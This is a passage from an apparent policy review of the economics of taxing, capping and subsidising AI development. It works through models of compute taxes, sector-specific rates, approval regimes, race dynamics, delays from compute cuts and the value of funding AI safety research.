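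He compared a single price with a single quantity only because both are simple. Combining them can do better than either alone. In the second column, the government could set a lower tax of $15.50 and also require a cut of at least 8.5 million units. If costs are high, the requirement produces a cut of 8.5 million, which is the best amount. If costs are low, the tax leads companies to cut 11.5 million, which is again the best amount. The combination gives the best cut in both cases only because the example has just two possible costs, but the example still provides a theoretical reason for felipecalerof's arrangement of a cap above a tax.

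### Different rates for different sectors

A regulator who chooses a tax must also decide whether everyone should pay the same rate. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, studied this for a technology that speeds up growth but may cause a disaster. In their model, every sector of the economy chooses between an old technology and the new one. Nobody knows at first whether a disaster is coming, and each year without one makes it less likely. If it comes, the damage is proportional to how capable the new technology has become, and some sectors cannot switch back to the old one. Schools, for example, might be unable to give up language models even after learning that they harm students. Companies bear only part of the damage, so they adopt the new technology too early.

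The best adoption path starts slowly and speeds up once a disaster looks unlikely. In the paper's numerical example, there is a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, and if it is, it arrives after 20 years on average. Half the sectors that use the new technology could not switch back to the old one, and the damage would be one to five times a sector's output. The old technology improves by 2% a year. If the new one improves by 2.6% a year, full adoption should take about 40 years, and if it improves by 3.8%, almost 60. Faster progress calls for slower adoption because the potential damage also grows faster, and because most of the benefits lie in the future, so a short delay loses little. In sectors where the damage would be smaller than the output, faster progress calls for faster adoption.

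The correct tax on each sector before any disaster is

tax = μλη(δ − γ)Q ÷ (ρ − g)

μ is the current probability that a disaster is coming, λ is the yearly rate at which it would arrive, and η is the chance that the sector could not switch back. The total damage is δ times the technology's productivity Q, of which the companies themselves bear γ times Q. ρ is the discount rate, 4% in the example, and g is the technology's growth rate.

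Take a sector where the damage would be four times output and companies would bear half of it. With 2.6% growth, the tax begins at

0.2 × 0.05 × 0.5 × (4 − 2) ÷ (0.04 − 0.026) = 0.71,

or 71% of the sector's output. After 20 years without a disaster it is about 30%. With 3.8% growth, it begins at 500% of output. A difference of 1.2 percentage points in a growth forecast therefore multiplies the tax by seven, which is a warning to anyone who hopes to read a rate off the formula.

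A single tax rate for all sectors fails for a different reason. Companies with the least to lose adopt the technology first, and a uniform tax delays them all without changing that order. Suppose AI-written disinformation would do damage worth five times output, of which social media platforms would bear one-fifth. In hospitals, the damage would be three times output, and hospitals would bear two-thirds of it. Hospitals should adopt first because the total damage there is lower. Under any uniform tax, however, platforms adopt first because their own losses would equal their output, while hospitals would lose twice theirs. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a single rate is enough only if ranking sectors by private losses gives the same order as ranking them by social damage.

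When separate rates are impractical, they suggest banning the technology in the most harmful sectors until a set date and leaving other sectors free to use it. Some version of this policy always improves on no regulation, and adding a uniform tax improves the outcome further.

The result supports taxing AI uses at different rates rather than charging a flat rate on compute, but it covers only the use of AI. In the model, the technology improves at the same pace whatever companies do, so no tax can slow the research that makes it more dangerous. Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that society learns about the danger equally fast however widely it uses the technology. If people learn mainly through use, some early experiments would be worth encouraging. To set the taxes, officials would need at least a rough idea of the damage in each sector. Acemoglu and Lensman think this is reasonable, and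 point to the European Union's AI Act, which already sorts uses by risk.

### Developers who think the danger is small

The companies in Acemoglu and Lensman's model ignore part of the harm but agree with everyone else about its probability. Real developers may disagree about the probability too. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) assumes that a developer is more optimistic than society and that the regulator cannot observe how optimistic. The developer can release a finished system to everyone, or test it on a limited group and then decide whether to release or withdraw it. The paper treats Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 as a real example of such a test.

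A developer could earn $100 million from a release that might do $2 billion of harm to the public. Society puts the chance of harm at 10%, so it expects $200 million of harm and would rather stop the release. The developer puts the chance at 2%. If the government taxes harm after it happens, the developer expects to pay only $40 million and goes ahead. The tax would stop the release if the developer shared society's estimate.

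The government could instead charge $200 million in advance, based on its own estimate, and the developer would then hold back. Testing is harder to tax well, because an optimistic developer expects the test to go well and lead to a profitable release, so it wants to test on more people than would be best for society. A perfect tax would correct for each developer's optimism, but developers would then pretend to be pessimists to pay less. A single rate per user that suits the average developer still leaves the most optimistic developers testing on too many people.

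Guerreiro and colleagues propose that the regulator limit the size of the test, then use the results to approve or refuse a full release. In their model, this achieves the best possible outcome without anyone having to know what the developer believes.

The paper's case against taxes is narrow. Even the simple tax leads to the right final release decision, because the regulator can set it at zero for a good system and at the full selling price for a bad one, but it leads to the wrong size of test. The paper also notes that a tax would match the approval policy if it jumped to take all of a developer's revenue when the developer departed from the approved plan. Such a tax would effectively be a legal limit.

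The case for approval also depends on what the developer has already decided. In the version that Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles issued in 2023 and revised in 2024, the developer first chooses how innovative a system to build, and more innovative systems are riskier. Testing and approval then fall short of the best outcome because the developer may build the wrong system. The 2026 version starts with a finished system, so its stronger result does not cover the decision to develop a dangerous model.

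Guerreiro and colleagues judge every policy by society's beliefs. If the regulator is too pessimistic, requiring approval blocks useful systems. A limited test may also fail to reveal a danger that appears once in a million uses. Guerreiro and colleagues accept that taxes on actual damage work well when developers know much more than regulators, the two sides mostly agree about the risks and courts can make developers pay. They also cite a 2025 paper by the economist Joshua Gans, which models a case without hidden disagreement and finds that taxes set in advance do achieve the best outcome.

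### Steering innovation towards workers

In *Steering Technological Progress*, Korinek and Stiglitz (2026) consider what companies choose to invent, though their aim is to protect workers' incomes. A government that could move money between people at no cost would not need to steer innovation for this purpose, because it could let companies produce as much as possible and then share out the proceeds. In an earlier draft (2021), they therefore assume a planner who cannot transfer money and can change incomes only by changing which technologies companies choose.

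The planner values an extra dollar more when it goes to a poorer person. The tax on an innovation is the amount it adds to total income minus the value the planner puts on the changes in people's incomes. Suppose a dollar counts as $1.50 when a worker receives it and as 50 cents when an owner of capital does. A driverless lorry system earns its owners $30 million and costs drivers $20 million. It adds $10 million to total income, but the planner values it at

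0.5 × $30 million − 1.5 × $20 million = −$15 million.

The system adds $10 million to total income, but the planner values it at −$15 million, so the tax is $10 million − (−$15 million) = $25 million, which is more than the income the system adds. An AI assistant for less-skilled workers raises wages by $10 million and reduces profits by $6 million, which adds $4 million to total income. The planner values it at $12 million, so it receives a subsidy of $8 million.

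These examples follow Korinek's contrast, in the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Steering AI to Enhance Jobs and Prepare for Future Transformation*, between autonomous vehicles that replace drivers and assistants that guide workers through complex tasks. Other cases are less obvious. The 2021 draft finds that a planner who wants higher wages should usually favour innovations that make capital more productive over those that make labour more productive. Capital and labour depend on each other, so an abundance of useful machines makes workers more valuable. A government that subsidised innovations because they sounded good for workers could therefore pick the wrong ones.

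Korinek and Stiglitz find that steering does more good where welfare systems work poorly. As technology reduces the value of labour, the benefit of steering first rises and then falls. Beyond a certain point, the government should rely more on redistribution, and steering serves people's well-being more than their productivity at work.

Relying on redistribution makes sense for lost wages, which money can replace, but much less sense for a pandemic or a loss of control over AI, which no payment could undo. To reduce those dangers, a government has reason to influence which technologies companies develop, even if its welfare system works perfectly.

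### The first developer to reach a capability

None of the three economic models of AI addresses one reader's objection to the 2023 data tax proposal, that most of the danger comes from the first company to reach a new level of capability.

Suppose the first model at a new level adds $10 billion of expected harm, and each of nine later models adds $100 million. The average is $1.09 billion per model. If the government taxes each model that amount, a leader that expects to earn $3 billion goes ahead, although society loses $7 billion. A follower that expects to earn $500 million gives up, although its model would have left society $400 million better off, and the leader faces less competition as a result.

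One reply is for a government to tax a company for each step by which its model exceeds the best existing one, so that the leader pays $10 billion and followers pay little. Companies would then have a reason to wait for another to go first, which would slow the frontier, as supporters of differential technological development want. They would also have a reason to hide how capable their internal models are. Officials would need a measure of capability that companies could not easily manipulate, and none of the published designs includes one.

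Another problem is that in a close race, a tax on the harm each company adds by itself would miss most of the harm. If a rival would reach the same capability six months later, the leader has only brought the harm forward by six months. At a discount rate of 4% a year, suffering $10 billion of harm six months early costs society about $200 million, so the tax would charge the leader $200 million and the rival almost nothing. Countries face the same problem in Bostrom's argument about B and H. The solution is to treat all the developers as a group and charge whichever one arrives first the full $10 billion, which requires an agreement that covers them all.

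The objection does not apply to every harm. Fraud and cyberattacks grow with the number of people who use a tool, and each additional company with a dangerous model gives thieves another place to steal it from. A steady charge per unit remains reasonable for these harms, but not for the danger of building something new.

### Disasters that cannot be undone

A government cannot collect a tax on damage if the damage has destroyed the company that owes the tax, or the government itself. Acemoglu and Lensman set such taxes aside partly because they may not be credible. Once a disaster has happened, companies stop using the technology wherever they can, so a tax at that stage would not change what they do.

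Bankruptcy has the same effect in smaller disasters. In the earlier example, a release would earn $100 million and has a 10% chance of doing $2 billion of harm. A developer that agrees with that estimate but can never pay more than its revenue expects a tax of only $10 million, so it releases the system. Guerreiro and colleagues find that a tax on expected harm, charged in advance, corrects the final release decision even when liability is limited, though it again leads to a test of the wrong size.

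Charging in advance is therefore the main reply, as in Acemoglu and Lensman's sector tax, but the rate must then be based on a forecast that nobody can safely test. A government can start with a rough tax rate for spam and adjust it as complaints come in, but if the harm is an irreversible disaster, it learns that the rate was too low only after the disaster has happened.

Bans also depend on forecasts, but a wide range of forecasts may support the same ban. Suppose experts estimate the expected harm of a release at anywhere from $1 billion to $100 billion, and officials believe it could earn at most $500 million. That range is too wide to identify the correct tax, but every estimate in it supports refusing permission. A $1 billion tax would also stop the release if officials were right about the profits. If the company expected to earn $2 billion, however, it would pay the tax and proceed,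 whereas a refusal would still stop it. Guerreiro and colleagues reach a similar policy for irreversible releases, allowing only those whose expected benefits exceed their expected harm.

### Paying the tax and carrying on

Critics also worry that a rich company will treat the tax as a fee. In Pigou's theory the tax has still worked, because a company that pays for all the harm it does and still makes a profit creates more value than it costs society. A weak response to a tax also doesn't always justify a cap. Companies that barely cut back may be those for which cutting back is very expensive, and a cap would force them to cut back anyway.

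The worry is justified when a company's profit exceeds the value of its work to society, as it can in a race for market share. Suppose being first with a new model is worth $5 billion to a company, but $4 billion of that is business taken from a rival with a similar model, so society gains only $1 billion. If the model does $2 billion of harm and the tax is $2 billion, the company pays it and keeps $3 billion, while society ends up $1 billion worse off. The tax would have to be $6 billion to reflect both the harm and the business taken from the rival.

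A government can raise the tax rate until it takes the entire profit, or add a cap that companies cannot pay to exceed. Both approaches are sound in theory. For a catastrophic use, the cap is safer because the government does not need to know how much a company would pay to win.

### The case for subsidising compute

Brian Albrecht (2026), in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, argues that even the direction of the tax may be wrong. He starts from a standard result by the economists Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees, that governments should avoid taxing goods that businesses use to make other goods. Compute is used in drug discovery, weather forecasting, fraud detection and much else, so a tax on it raises the price of them all. Albrecht repeats Korinek and Lee Lockwood's comparison of a compute tax to a tax on steel during the industrial revolution. He also argues that data centres are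 capital, and that taxing capital that can easily move or shrink ends up lowering wages.

These arguments are strong against a compute tax meant to raise revenue but weaker against a corrective tax. If steel mills poison a river, a charge on the pollution makes the economy more efficient even though steel is an input to other goods. Albrecht's list of useful applications is still an argument against taxing all compute alike.

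Albrecht's second argument uses Pigou's own principle. Companies that make and use chips may teach others how to make and use them better and more cheaply, and customers may find uses that the makers never expected and cannot charge for. If these benefits to outsiders exceed the harm, the correct tax on compute is negative, meaning a subsidy. Albrecht doubts that anyone knows enough to design one. Much of the learning may stay inside the chipmaker Nvidia, which would then already profit from it and need no subsidy. He is also wary of arguments from externalities, because people can use them to assert either that AI is wonderful or that it is deadly. He is more confident that the case for a tax is not obvious.

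Varying the rate by use partly solves this problem. Suppose an hour of chip time spent on drug discovery gives outsiders $3 of useful knowledge and does $1 of harm, so it should get a $2 subsidy. An hour spent on a riskier project gives the same $3 of knowledge but does $10 of harm, so it should be taxed $7. Any flat rate would be wrong for at least one of them.

It is harder to decide whether to tax or subsidise frontier research, because the knowledge that spreads from it can be dangerous. If one laboratory's methods help others build a system that designs pathogens, the learning that Albrecht would count as a benefit is at least partly a harm. Economic theory shows how to combine the two effects in a single tax or subsidy rate, but not which effect is larger.

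## Models of slowing capabilities and paying for safety

Supporters of differential taxation expect it to slow risky AI capabilities and raise money for safety. The length of the delay would depend mainly on how fast companies are adding compute, because rapid growth soon replaces whatever compute the tax removes.

### The delay from a cut in compute

Suppose a developer's compute grows by a factor of G each year, and a tax permanently removes a share r of it. The developer then reaches any given amount of compute d years late, once growth has made up for the missing share:

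G^d = 1 ÷ (1 − r), so d = ln(1 ÷ (1 − r)) ÷ ln G

Here ln is the natural logarithm. With a 10% cut and fourfold yearly growth, the delay is 0.105 ÷ 1.386 = 0.076 years, or about four weeks.

Several growth rates could be used for G. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from a research group that tracks the industry, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and the capacity of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives rougher estimates that OpenAI's total compute grew about fourfold a year through 2025 and that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025.

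| What is growing | Growth a year | Delay from a 10% cut | From a 20% cut | From a 50% cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier models | 5× | 3.4 weeks | 7.2 weeks | 5.2 months |
| OpenAI's total compute | 4× | 4.0 weeks | 8.4 weeks | 6.0 months |
| World stock of AI compute | 3× | 5.0 weeks | 10.6 weeks | 7.6 months |
| Capacity of new chips sold | 2.5× | 6.0 weeks | 12.7 weeks | 9.1 months |

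The calculation for the invented schedule for three uses put the delay from a 20% cut at about five months, based on the growth of capital spending. Two months is a better estimate, because compute grows faster than spending as each dollar buys better chips every year.

If a developer's compute grows fourfold each year, a tax would have to remove 75% of it to gain one year of delay and 94% to gain two. Some advocates of a slowdown want a much longer delay. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, wants to delay superintelligence to 2040.

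The formula starts from the cut in compute, and a tax may not produce the cut its designers expect. In the invented schedule, a 25% tax removed 20% of frontier research. If companies were half as responsive to the price, the same tax would remove about 11%, and the delay would halve. Because chip factories take years to build, a tax on all computing might for a while only lower the price that chip and cloud companies can charge, with the same number of chips still running. A tax on frontier R&D alone would move chips to other customers. There are many of them, since Epoch AI estimates that the five best-resourced developers together used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

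*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates that better methods make training compute about 3.5 times as productive each year. If the tax didn't slow that progress, the combined annual growth factor would be 4 × 3.5 = 14, and a 10% cut in compute would cause a delay of only two weeks. But developers find many of these methods through experiments, which also use compute. If the tax cuts experiments by 10% as well, methods fall behind too, and the delay eventually returns to four weeks.

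### A tax that lowers the growth rate

A tax has a much larger effect if it reduces growth itself, because the gap then widens every year. If yearly growth falls from G to H, a level of compute that was T years away arrives late by

delay = T × (ln G ÷ ln H − 1)

| Effect of the tax | Delay to a level 3 years away | Delay to a level 5 years away |
|---|---|---|
| One-off cut of 10% | 4 weeks | 4 weeks |
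| Growth falls from 4× to 3.6× | 3 months | 5 months |
| Growth falls from 4× to 3× | 9 months | 16 months |
| Growth falls from 4× to 2× | 3 years | 5 years |

Whitfill and colleagues reach a similar result for capabilities. They measure capabilities by time horizon, the length of software task, in human working time, that an AI agent can complete with a given reliability. In their model, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon. Under OpenAI's projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028, AI that completes month-long tasks with 50% reliability would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. AI that completes them with 80% reliability would arrive seven years later than the simple trend implies.

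Their evidence comes from two families of AI models. Within each family, the models share methods but differ in training compute. They found that a single slope fits both families well, but do not regard this as decisive. Their model also assumes that a shortage of compute, rather than of researchers, limits the search for better methods. If AI systems could do the research themselves and speed it up without more chips, a tax on compute would gain less time.

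A constant tax rate raises the price of compute only once, so it produces the one-off cut. If buyers respond to price as they do in the invented schedule, holding growth at threefold would take a tax of 33% in the first year, 78% in the second and 137% in the third. A constant tax lowers growth only if a company buys next year's compute with this year's revenue. A tax that takes a tenth of that money every year then reduces growth from fourfold to 3.6-fold, though outside investors weaken this effect by making up the difference.

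Growth in AI companies' compute may slow even without a tax. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic had 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that at recent rates they would use about 80% within five years. After that, their compute could grow only as fast as the world total. If spending on new chips also levelled off, better chips would still increase the capacity companies buy by about 49% a year. A 10% cut would then cause a delay of about three months, so the same tax could slow AI more in the 2030s than today.

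### Critical windows and overhang

A delay helps only if people can use the extra time. felipecalerof calls the range of capabilities in which preparation helps most a "critical window". For the risk that AI systems pursue goals nobody intended, this window might begin when models are advanced enough that researchers can study the problem directly and use the models to help with the research, and end when models could cause a catastrophe. A one-off cut in compute delays all later progress by the same amount, so developers would reach a future window later but spend no more time in it.

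A temporary pause can do worse because of overhang. Chips and methods keep improving while developers hold back, so developers can move faster after the pause than they did before it. Suppose capability stands at 50 on some scale and grows fourfold a year, and the critical window runs from 100 to 400. Suppose also that after a pause, developers catch up by growing capability 16-fold a year until it is back on the old trend.

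| Policy | Enters the window | Leaves the window | Time in the window |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Month 6 | Month 18 | 12 months |
| Six-month pause now | Month 9 | Month 18 | 9 months |
| Six-month pause on reaching 200 | Month 6 | Month 21 | 15 months |
| Growth of 2× a year inside the window | Month 6 | Month 30 | 24 months |

The early pause loses three months of the most useful time and does not postpone the end of the window. The example assumes that developers catch up completely, whereas felipecalerof expects them to catch up only partly. If the pause came much earlier, developers would catch up before the window opened, and the time inside it would not change. A slowdown helps if it lasts while developers pass through the window.

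Nobody knows exactly where a window begins, which favours a tax or cap that officials can tighten as evidence comes in. But a long slowdown gets harder to enforce as the overhang grows, since more companies and countries can afford to cross the limit and each would gain more by crossing it. However, the overhang may shrink by itself. Chip manufacturers learn by producing in volume, so weaker demand would slow the improvement of chips over several years. A longer slowdown also gives thieves more time to steal a dangerous model and rivals more time to copy it.

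Many people in the AI industry worry about the period in which AI takes over AI research. IFP, a US think tank, reports that in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" such research through international coordination.

Whether extra time reduces danger depends on what safety researchers achieve with it. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models the period between AI that automates software engineering and AI that surpasses top experts at virtually everything. Gan takes the main figures from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, in which the period lasts 18 months at full speed and there is a 75% chance that people lose control of AI. In the model, the danger grows with each month that a dangerous system is running and with each advance in capability.

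If safety research achieves nothing, holding capability research to 7.7% of compute stretches the period to 30 months and raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because people spend longer alongside dangerous systems. Under the same assumption, a one-year pause at the start lowers the chance by 4.7 points, because the developer resumes with more compute and passes the most dangerous levels quickly. The compute overhang is helpful here, provided that faster jumps in capability are not disproportionately dangerous. A pause that starts after about month 13 raises the risk.

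If safety research works, limiting capability research and reserving compute for safety lowers the chance of catastrophe by 15 to 71 percentage points across ten versions of how that research might work. Gan notes that nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides. A government that taxed frontier research but spent nothing on safety would be relying on delay alone, which can increase the risk in his scenario.

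### How a tax changes the race

The delay formula treats a tax as a cut in compute, but a tax can also change how strongly companies want to be first. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies racing through the same 18-month period for a commercial prize. Each gains from arriving early but bears only part of the danger its speed creates. They devote half of their compute to capability research. Requiring all three to use the single research share that maximises their combined payoff would stretch the period to 69 months and lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 6%.

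If all three halve their research, the period lasts only four months longer. The formula gives six months, which his model would approach over a longer period. One company also achieves little by slowing down alone. If it cuts its research almost to zero, its rivals reduce theirs only from 50% to 35% of their compute, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%.

Shrinking the prize has a much bigger effect. Gan tries a case in which the prize makes up a quarter of the industry's final value instead of half. A government could produce the same change by taking two-thirds of the winner's prize, with everything else unchanged, though Gan does not describe it as a tax. Research falls from 50% of compute to 8%, the period lengthens to 29 months, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 49%. The tax on unusually high profits that Faivre and Cen suggest might therefore make companies hurry less, even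 if it did not steer them towards safer work.

The size of that effect is very uncertain. Gan chose the strength of the contest so that the companies would spend half their compute on research, and adding a fourth company raises that share to 95%. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the contest also explains less of the gap between racing and the common rule.

### When a subsidy for safety backfires

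Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, examine what happens when somebody lowers the price of compute for companies in a race. In their model, each company buys compute and divides it between performance and safety:

performance = B × (compute for performance)^β

safety = A × (compute for safety)^α ÷ performance^θ

A and B measure how productive the company is at each kind of work, and α and β measure how quickly the results grow with compute. θ measures how much harder a more capable system is to make safe. Safety is scored as the odds that the company avoids causing a disaster, so a score of 4 means odds of 4 to 1, or an 80% chance.

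A company's chance of winning equals its share of total performance. The winner receives a prize if no disaster happens, and everyone suffers a loss if one does. In the main version, any company can cause the disaster, and in another version only the winner can.

Suppose α and β are both 0.5, and cheap compute leads a company to quadruple both uses. Its performance doubles, and its safety score would too if capability brought no extra danger. With θ at 0.5, the score rises from 4 to 5.7, and the chance of avoiding disaster rises from 80% to 85%. With θ at 2, the score falls from 4 to 2, and the chance falls to 67%. When the companies are identical, a general subsidy for compute reduces safety and a tax on compute increases it whenever θ is greater than α ÷ β, which is 1 in this example.

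A modest subsidy for one company can intensify the race, leading rivals to cut corners on safety to keep up. A huge subsidy makes the race safe, because rivals can no longer compete and the favoured company can concentrate on safety. This second result assumes that the company cares only about winning. If it also wants a more capable system for its own sake, it may use its advantage to improve performance instead.

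The model reliably supports subsidising the more careful company only if its rival thinks safety is almost effortless and only the winner can cause a disaster. When the two companies differ a little, helping the careful one often makes things worse, since the careless rival responds by neglecting safety. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind in a simplified race were more inclined to choose unsafe development, which gives some support to this assumption about rivals.

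These warnings apply to cheap compute, which a company can use for either purpose. Eyal and Arbel's research credit would reward only safety spending, so it avoids the most direct way a subsidy can backfire. Jensen and colleagues suggest studying discounts for companies that commit to a set level of safety. They tested their claims numerically, at selected values, and did not prove them mathematically.

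Even money tied to safety can speed up a race, because a company that thinks its work is safer has less reason to slow down. In Gan's race model, making safety research 25% more productive would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 63% if companies kept the same pace. Because they speed up, it falls only to 66%. Across productivity improvements of 25% to 100%, this speeding up cancels between 26% and 34% of the gain. Most of the benefit remains, which supports spending on safety but also suggests combining it with a limit on speed.

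Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, are more favourable to rewards. They find that in several scenarios, rewarding developers who take precautions can speed up development while keeping it safe. Jensen and colleagues point out that in the same work, penalties for unsafe development can suppress useful innovation, whereas rewards do not. Speed counts as an advantage in that model, but a supporter of differential technological development would want to know which technologies the companies were developing faster.

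### How much safety is worth

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) starts from the value that US agencies place on a life, about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than annual US output per person, about $85,000. He compares this with Covid-19, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a disease with a death rate of about 0.3%.

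The model's main case assumes a 1% chance of extinction from AI in about ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending one full year of GDP removes half of the removable part. The main case gives no weight to future generations. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. In 10 million simulations with different assumptions, the best amount averages 8.1% of GDP. It is at least 1% of GDP in 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%, mostly where the risk is small or spending does little to reduce it.

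These figures, from the March 2025 version, are hard to reconcile with Jones's own value of life. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 per person and removes only a third of the 1% risk, yet removing all of it would be worth just $100,000. The model appears to compare ten years of spending with a value of life measured in single years of income. A simpler check on the main case is to consider spending one year of GDP, which costs $85,000 per person and removes a quarter of the risk. That reduction is worth $25,000 if the risk is 1% and $125,000 if it is 5%. Jones cites a survey of AI researchers whose median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the question, so very large spending could still be justified if one accepts those estimates.

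The case for more modest spending does not depend on his percentages. At $10 million a life, the lives of about 340 million Americans are worth $3,400 trillion. The $19.5 billion a year from the invented schedule would be worth the cost if each year's spending lowered the chance of extinction by six in a million.

### What safety receives now

Current public spending is tiny by comparison. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation can receive at most $10 million for fiscal year 2026, while 1% of US GDP is about $290 billion. At the value of life used above, the centre's budget would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of extinction by three in a billion.

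Companies, universities, non-profits and governments all do safety research, but companies probably control the largest sums. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI. One per cent of that, the low end of the share its safety team reportedly got, would be $500 million, 50 times the federal centre's maximum budget. A tax credit that moved a few per cent of company compute towards safety could therefore matter more than a large increase in public grants.

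It is less clear whether either could be spent well. Faivre and Cen describe much of the government's capacity to oversee AI as underfunded, but they also note that governments struggle to compete with companies for AI experts and that many auditing and testing tools are still immature. A public body whose budget suddenly grew 100-fold could not hire 100 times as many specialists, but it could more easily buy compute, pay outside laboratories for tests or offer prizes.

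Returns may also fall as spending rises. In Gan's models, quadrupling the share of compute that goes to safety makes researchers learn only 1.5 times as fast. Gan assumed that figure, so it is not evidence about real laboratories, and a funding agency would need to measure the actual effect. If the agency increased grants in stages and checked whether new methods still worked on more capable models, it could learn where extra money stops helping.

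### When safety money matters most

The amount of money needed for safety may change as AI improves. Researchers call the extra cost of making an AI system safe a "safety tax", though it is not a government tax. One argument about "safety tax dynamics" is that this cost will rise and then fall.

AI systems about as capable as people have limited ways to threaten humanity, because they would struggle to build an independent base of power or run a secret laboratory with enough compute. Far more capable systems would be dangerous, but by then researchers, with help from earlier AI, may have worked out how to build them safely. The risk would be greatest in between, when AI is somewhat better than people at research and strategy. At that stage, AI might also automate capability research faster than safety research, because progress in capabilities is easier to measure.

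If the argument is right, a constant yearly safety budget would be too small when safety spending mattered most. A government could instead save part of the early revenue, or spend it on AI tools that will later do safety research and help rival developers reach agreements. Gan finds some support for waiting. In a version of his scenario where safety research becomes more productive as AI improves and early findings lose some of their value, the best time for a one-year pause is about halfway through the 18 months.

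But waiting is risky because nobody can be sure of recognising the peak. If capability research accelerates sharply, the peak might last only months, and there may be no trained researchers or tested methods to fund by then. Some work also has to be done early to address the dangers of the first systems.

### Safety work that makes AI more capable

Some safety research also speeds up the progress in capabilities that the tax is meant to slow. For example, researchers developed training on human feedback partly so that AI systems would do what people want, but it also helped turn language models into popular chatbots.

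Suppose companies spend $100 billion a year on capability research, and a government funds $2 billion of safety research, a fifth of which helps capabilities as much as ordinary capability research does. The government's funding then adds 0.4% to total capability research. With fourfold annual growth, the delay formula implies that this brings progress forward by about one day.

The average can mislead because a single idea may have an effect far out of proportion to its cost. Training on human feedback, for example, improved chatbots more than its share of research budgets would suggest. A funding agency could reduce the risk that safety grants advance capabilities by favouring work that is less likely to make models more useful, such as tests for dangerous abilities and security against theft. It could also ask outside reviewers to consider the effect on capabilities before researchers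 publish. But Gan warns that it is harder to tell safety research from capability research than to tell training models from serving customers, so some grants would go to the wrong work.

Overlap between safety and capability also has an advantage, because companies will pay for safety without a subsidy when their customers demand it. Jensen and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, which customers are unlikely to buy unless they are both capable and safe. Public money adds more where customers have little reason to pay, such as for testing whether a model would help an amateur make a dangerous virus.

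## Statistical studies of taxes and subsidies on other technologies

Models of AI races rely on assumptions about how strongly companies respond to prices. In other industries, economists can measure the response because fuel prices, carbon charges and research subsidies have differed between countries and over time, and patent records show what companies invented. Most of this evidence comes from energy.

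### How a subsidy can redirect research

Economists use the term directed technical change for research that moves towards whichever technology is more profitable. *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues, 2012) models an economy that produces everything from two inputs, one clean and one dirty, such as electricity from wind and electricity from coal. Each scientist chooses to improve the technology with the higher expected profit.

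Three forces affect that choice. The input made with the less advanced technology is scarcer, so its price is higher, which attracts scientists to that technology. The technology with more users offers a larger market for new machines, and the more advanced technology gives scientists more to build on. When one input can easily replace the other, market size and existing knowledge outweigh price, and research goes to the technology that is already ahead. Dirty technology starts ahead in the model, so without a policy all research goes to it and the economy ends in environmental disaster.

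If discoveries are equally likely in both fields, then roughly

profit from clean research ÷ profit from dirty research = (C ÷ D)^((1 − α)(ε − 1))

C and D are the productivities of clean and dirty technology. α is the share of income spent on machines, which the paper sets at one-third. ε, the elasticity of substitution, measures how readily buyers switch between the inputs when their relative price changes.

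If clean technology is half as productive as dirty technology and ε is 3, the exponent is 4/3 and clean research earns 40% as much as dirty research. A subsidy that adds a little over 150% to the profits of clean research would then move every scientist to clean research. Clean technology would improve by 2% a year while dirty technology did not improve, and it would catch up in about 35 years. After that, scientists would stay in clean research without a subsidy because it would pay better.

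This result depends on ε:

| How well clean replaces dirty | Value of ε | What prevents disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Strong substitutes | 1.5 or more | A temporary research subsidy, if the environment starts in good enough condition |
| Weak substitutes | Between 1 and 1.5 | Permanent intervention |
| Complements | Below 1 | An end to long-run growth |

The best policy combines a carbon tax, which reduces pollution now, with a research subsidy, which changes what people invent. A government could use the tax alone for both purposes, but in one case with ε at 10 the tax would have to start 40 times higher. Delaying the policy also does damage, because scientists keep improving the dirty technology in the meantime. In another case with ε at 10, a ten-year delay does as much damage as an 8.5% cut in consumption in every period.

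Acemoglu and colleagues chose the values 3 and 10 for illustration and did not estimate them. With a value of 3 and the higher of their two discount rates, the best policy moves research to clean technology only around year 50, and the carbon tax rises for more than 185 years.

An earlier version of the paper, *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues, 2009), added a second country to the model and found that the best policy involves global coordination. But if clean and dirty inputs are close enough substitutes, regulation in the rich North alone may avert disaster.

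### Fuel prices and the direction of invention

*Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change* (Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues, 2016) provides a direct test using car industry patents from 80 countries over several decades. It classifies patents on electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles as clean and those on internal combustion engines as dirty. Each company sells in a different mix of countries, so the paper calculates a fuel price, including tax, for each company, using its patents to indicate which markets mattered to it.

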